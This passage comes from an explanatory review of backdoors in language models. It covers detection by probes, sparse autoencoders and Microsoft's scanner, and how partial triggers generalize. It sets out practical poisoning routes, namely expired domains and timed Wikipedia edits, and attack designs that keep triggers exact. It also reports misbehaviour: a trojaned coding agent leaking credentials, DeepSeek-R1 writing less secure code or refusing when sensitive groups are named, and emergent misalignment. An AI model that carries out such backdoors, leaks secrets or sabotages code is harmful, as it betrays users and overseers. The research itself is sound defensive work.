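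A probe can also succeed just by recognising the trigger's words. When the clean inputs were ordinary text, many probes worked well on the input vectors, before the model had done any processing. Reese and colleagues therefore made a second set of clean inputs that ended with the last word of the trigger. Probes on the input vectors then did no better than chance, but most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. The models seem to have recognised the complete trigger in their early layers.

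Even a very accurate probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied trojans that switch the output to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the overlapping features that superposition produces. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet turning them off rarely stopped the switch, and turning them on rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had more effect. Turning some of them off could stop the switch, and turning on a few could cause it without the trigger.

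Reese and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders on a small question-answering model. The trigger changed which features were active, but harmless inputs produced similar changes, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature belonged to the trojan.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for planted triggers without needing any triggered prompts. It first extracts text that the model has memorised. When they gave a trojaned model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often produced whole poisoned samples, including the trigger. In one group of 12 models, the leaked text matched poisoned samples more closely than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both. The scanner generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings and collects the phrases that recur into a manageable list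 of candidate triggers.

It then places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and computes a score. Leaving out corrections for empty and repetitive outputs, the score is the average over those prompts of

$$\gamma A + \delta H + \frac{\zeta}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

where a low score is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

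- $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- $H$ is the average entropy of the next $S$ tokens, a measure of how varied the output could be. Entropy is about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes it towards 0.
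- The last term measures how likely the model still is to produce its normal answer, whose tokens are $b_t$. $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

The first of these effects seems to contradict Lyu's finding that triggers attract attention, but Lyu mainly studied classifiers, where the trigger has to affect the final label directly. In a chat model, the answer can attend to the trigger even if the rest of the request doesn't. This explanation would also fit Reese and colleagues' test of Llama 2, where the trigger was at the end of the request and almost everything after it was the answer.

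Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour, for example by making its answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical. It detected 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed phrase. In the other five, either the trigger was missing from the candidates or the search ranked a different phrase, often a piece of the payload, above it. On three families of these models, the scanner's detection rates ranged from 67% to 100%, compared with 43% to 92% for BAIT.

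The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model write insecure code much more often. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the string as an approximate trigger. But it was a fragment of code for executing a command, so it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

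The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. This effect resembles a weak natural trojan.

The tests favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models until they stopped improving, which made it easier for them to memorise the poisoned examples. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens might leak much less. The scanner also isn't entirely independent of the payload, because the researchers used different weights and a different final check for insecure code than for fixed phrases.

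Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that someone planted to identify a model as their own.

The scanner probably has more trouble with topics than with phrases, because a topic or tone gives it no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the trojan. This tested only the scanner's leakage signal, with a single sampling setting.

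### Why approximate triggers sometimes work

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a trojan, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by choosing tokens at random from the real trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the trojan about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens. In two of these models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except a punctuation mark, yet it activated the trojan every time.

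Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found triggers that generalized even more broadly. Lelle trained adapters for a model that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The trigger was a citation of one section of a particular RFC (a numbered internet standards document), and the payload was the label "harmless". With 50 poisoned samples, citing a different RFC activated the backdoor 96% of the time.

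These findings seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, whose models usually ignored strings that resembled the trigger. The fine-tuning experiments differed in several ways:

| Study | Approximate trigger | Share of training data poisoned | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A different phrase that looked similar | 10% in one model | 7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Some of the trigger's own tokens | 50% | From rarely to almost always, depending on the model |
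| Lelle | A citation of another RFC | 8% | 96% |

The choice of approximate trigger probably explains much of the conflict. Lelle also tried citations with the same structure that named other bodies, such as ISO, and these activated the trojan only 17% of the time. For the same adapter, a tester would have reported a near-trigger accuracy of 83% using those citations but 4% using other RFCs. The model had learned to respond to the token "RFC", not to technical citations in general. A high near-trigger accuracy therefore shows only that the tested strings rarely activate the trojan.

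More poison also seems to make the trigger less exact, as concentrated poisoning temporarily did with Souly and colleagues' trigger. In Lelle's experiment, with 20 poisoned samples, the exact trigger succeeded 53% of the time and other RFCs succeeded 26% of the time. With 25 samples, the rates were 100% and 92%.

Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the trigger and later learns the more general rule. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of citation push the model towards the label "harmless", the exact one a little more strongly, and that with enough poison either push is strong enough to change the label. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because the figures for each amount of poison come from a single adapter.

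Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini responded much less to partial triggers than the other models did, but they saw no clear relationship between the models' differences and model size or fine-tuning method. When Lelle used the RFC trigger on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the trojan responded to the citation's first word, "per", instead of "RFC". Any prefix that began with "per" activated the trojan about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of ordinary English words, the trojan still responded to versions with small changes in wording, but not to any other kind of prefix.

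These results fit the prediction that a trigger is only as exact as the training data requires. In Lelle's data, the whole citation, the word "RFC" and the word "per" all predicted the payload. The data didn't determine which of them a model would learn, and different models learned different ones.

An attacker who wants the model to respond only to the exact trigger can add normal training examples that contain part of it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes such an attack, where the payload is meant to appear only when four words occur in the right order. Partial triggers would then be of little use to a scanner.

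Such a trojan may still leave traces in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested triggers alongside decoys, phrases that shared part of the trigger but had normal answers. The method ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary using the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The first version recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases where the attacker had pushed the signal deeper into the network. A version that accounted for the surrounding context recovered it in all 12.

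### Comparing triggers with adversarial prompts

The most direct test of whether planted triggers and adversarial strings work through the same mechanism would be to find one of each that causes the same payload in one model, then disable the internal features the trigger depends on. If the adversarial string still worked, the mechanisms would have to be at least partly different. Such experiments seem to be rare. Yu, Zhou and colleagues note in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that research on the internal workings of unsafe behaviour has tended to study jailbreaks and overlook trojans, so most evidence about the two comes from separate models.

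The best evidence about how a trigger's effect travels through a model comes from Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless trojan during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry this effect by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking how the output changed. They compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the model's ordinary choice of language. Across three model sizes, the two sets shared between three and six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). In a model with 1,000 heads, two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

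Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trojan takes over existing language components instead of forming a new circuit. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), however, reports that the trigger's signal travels in directions that the model's ordinary representation of language doesn't use. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write in French. The two findings are compatible, because one attention head can carry several signals in different directions. The trojan may carry its signal separately but rely on ordinary components to produce the output.

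If so, planted triggers and adversarial prompts could start differently and converge later. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) offers some indirect support. Adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. A jailbreak might well have the same effect, since it has to get past the same refusal. But we would expect this effect from almost anything that made the model comply, so we could infer little from it about how each attack produced it.

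The same study found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. As with the random strings in the 2024 contest, a test on a clean model would be needed to show whether those words activated the trojan.

If trojans and jailbreaks converge on a shared stage of processing, that would explain why latent adversarial training helped against both, since it could block the harmful output there. A detector trained only on jailbreaks might then miss a planted trigger in the earlier layers, where the trigger's signal could look quite different.

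## Evidence from deployed models and the public web

Researchers planted almost all of the trojans described so far, so the experiments show what attackers could do but not whether anyone has done it. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is about attackers' access to training data, because researchers can measure that access without attacking anyone. The evidence about deployed models is much weaker.

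### How much training data an outsider can alter

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied two ways for an outsider to get poisoned samples into widely used datasets. One exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Once a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later.

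In each of the ten datasets studied, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Even new datasets were exposed. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought control of about 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

These purchases would matter only if people were still downloading the datasets. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of that address's requests. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

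They also simulated an attack by training an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen picture in about 60% of cases. This attack has no trigger that works across many inputs, so it isn't a trojan, but someone planting a trojan could use the same access to the training data.

The second method targets Wikipedia. Its editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but people who build training sets use periodic snapshots of the site instead of the live pages. A malicious edit that is present when the snapshot process reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently. The process was predictable enough for an attacker to estimate when it would reach a given article and make the edit shortly beforehand, when editors were less likely to undo it in time.

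Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits that a well-timed attack could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though the share of tokens could differ. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no test edits, for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that edit limits and account bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

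The 6.5% is a success rate for individual edits. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 timed edits on average to plant the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish trojan. Wikipedia would probably detect an attack on that scale, although an attacker who chose rarely visited articles might need far fewer edits.

Dataset builders have fixed part of the first problem. Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if an image changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images originally in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Many users may therefore leave the check off. Three large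 datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia snapshots capture articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 89.5% of articles from a brief malicious edit. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. They told Wikipedia about the weakness, but the 2024 version of their paper doesn't report that Wikipedia had adopted either proposal.

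Neither fix protects a language model trained on the general web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to remove malicious ones. Buying an expired domain doesn't let an attacker change pages the archive has already stored, but an attacker can publish new pages for the archive to collect.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed owners and was serving different images, but the new owner was only showing ads. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but this is weak evidence because they checked only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

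### Planted triggers in released models

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious trigger in the weights of a released language model. Some lists of incidents include demonstrations, which can give the impression that there is one. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, for instance, says this kind of attack has happened "in the wild", but its example is the edited model that Mithril Security uploaded as a demonstration. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of planting a trojan in a few neurons.

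However, attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malware. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models on the Hugging Face site that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded them. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found adapter files there that ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The site had flagged the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them when Ali reported them.

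This malware runs when someone loads the file, whatever the user later types, and the model's weights need not encode any unusual behaviour. Microsoft recommends checking for it with ordinary malware scanners, but these can't find a trojan that a model has learned. The incidents do show that attackers already use the sites where people would download trojaned weights.

Some also claim that public text has poisoned commercial models, accidentally or deliberately. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* attributes a jailbreak of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to training on public repositories of jailbreak prompts. Lakera's *Training Data Poisoning* claims that a short phrase turned off the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4 because posts on X had contained so many jailbreaks. Neither developer is known to have confirmed these claims.

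These claims are plausible but hard for outsiders to test. Jailbreaks often work on models that have never seen them, so a successful prompt doesn't show that poisoned data made the model vulnerable to it. The best test would be to train a second model without the suspect text, which only the developer could realistically do. Even if the text were the cause, it would count as a trojan only if someone had published it to plant the behaviour, not just to share a jailbreak.

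The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that released models contain no trojans. Even when a trojan activates, the victim may blame a bug, a jailbreak or a malicious instruction in a document. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a test in which the company ProjectDiscovery hid a trojan in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers said that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a trojan.

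The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against trojans that are more likely to be discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a popular model contains a trojan. If a trojan would have had only a 5% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 19%. If that chance was 80%, the estimate falls to about 5%. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against trojans that often cause obvious harm, but weak evidence against one that an attacker is saving for a few targets. Attackers may also have had little reason to use trojans so far, since malware and adversarial prompts are often easier.

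### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of trigger-like behaviour in a deployed model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt's description of the customer, which was irrelevant to the code. Some descriptions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

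CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of descriptions and ran each task five times, which gave 250 responses per combination. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results. Another language model judged how secure the code was.

When the prompt had no added description, 19% of responses contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases, its private reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal.

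The gap in the Tibet example could be due to chance. If each rate comes from 250 independent responses, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, it would produce three or four such gaps on average, even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike says several descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

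The baseline may also be wrong for this example. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (Tom's Hardware), citing the *Washington Post*, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure comes from the same test, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. But the rate for the Islamic State was 42.1%, which chance alone is very unlikely to explain. The model refused 61% of requests for that group, so the tasks it wrote code for may have been unusual. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it treated refusals when calculating the rates.

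The judge is another possible source of error. It agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether code was vulnerable, but the human checked only 85 responses, fewer than one per combination. If the judge was harsher on code that mentioned a sensitive group, this check would probably have missed it.

CrowdStrike compared several models without the political descriptions but did not publish the other models' rates when the descriptions were included, so it is unclear how unusual R1 is. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports a failed attempt to repeat the finding but warns that the method may have caused the failure. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between a user's demographic background and code security in GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5. That suggests irrelevant personal details don't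 always make code less secure, but the study didn't test politically sensitive groups or R1.

### Explanations that don't require a trojan

If the effect is real, deliberate sabotage is one possible explanation. A trojan that only raised the rate from 19% to 27% would be far less reliable than those in the planting experiments, though an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion might accept that. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

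CrowdStrike instead suggests emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. Training R1 to follow the Party's positions might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which might then have affected the code it wrote.

Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models and found that most of those that treated politically sensitive questions about China differently from similar questions were Chinese. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature of R1 linked to alignment with the Chinese government. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical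 of China.

It is much less certain that political training causes a model to write insecure code. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, where training on insecure code causes bad behaviour elsewhere. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, one of which was DeepSeek-V3.1, a close relative of R1. DeepSeek's models may be unusually susceptible to this effect, but the result doesn't show that political training makes them write insecure code.

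Trigger-like behaviour can also develop without anyone choosing a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. They seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the training data. The models had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the bad examples, much as a trojaned model behaves badly when its trigger appears.

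Simpler explanations are also possible. Tom's Hardware reports a suggestion that the training data may contain better code from the United States than from Tibet. R1's code might also be worse when a request comes close to triggering a refusal. Testing prompts that mention equally obscure but politically neutral regions would help separate these explanations, as would comparing R1 with a version from before its political training.

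Published code models have natural triggers too. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found them in several normally trained models, including the large model StarCoder. In one example, renaming one variable in an insecure snippet moved it from sixth to second in the results of a search for code that reads credentials. Reese and colleagues warn that natural trojans make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

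Testing a deployed model can therefore show that a condition changes its behaviour, but rarely why, or whether anyone intended the change. When the model is tested through an online service, the result may also depend on something the host has added or removed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not.

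Better records would narrow down the possible causes of R1's worse code. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since its publisher signed it. If R1's code got worse in a validly signed copy, a later distributor could not have tampered with the weights, but the cause could still be sabotage by the developer, poisoned training data or an accident. Telling these causes apart would require the training data and intermediate versions of the model, which developers rarely release.
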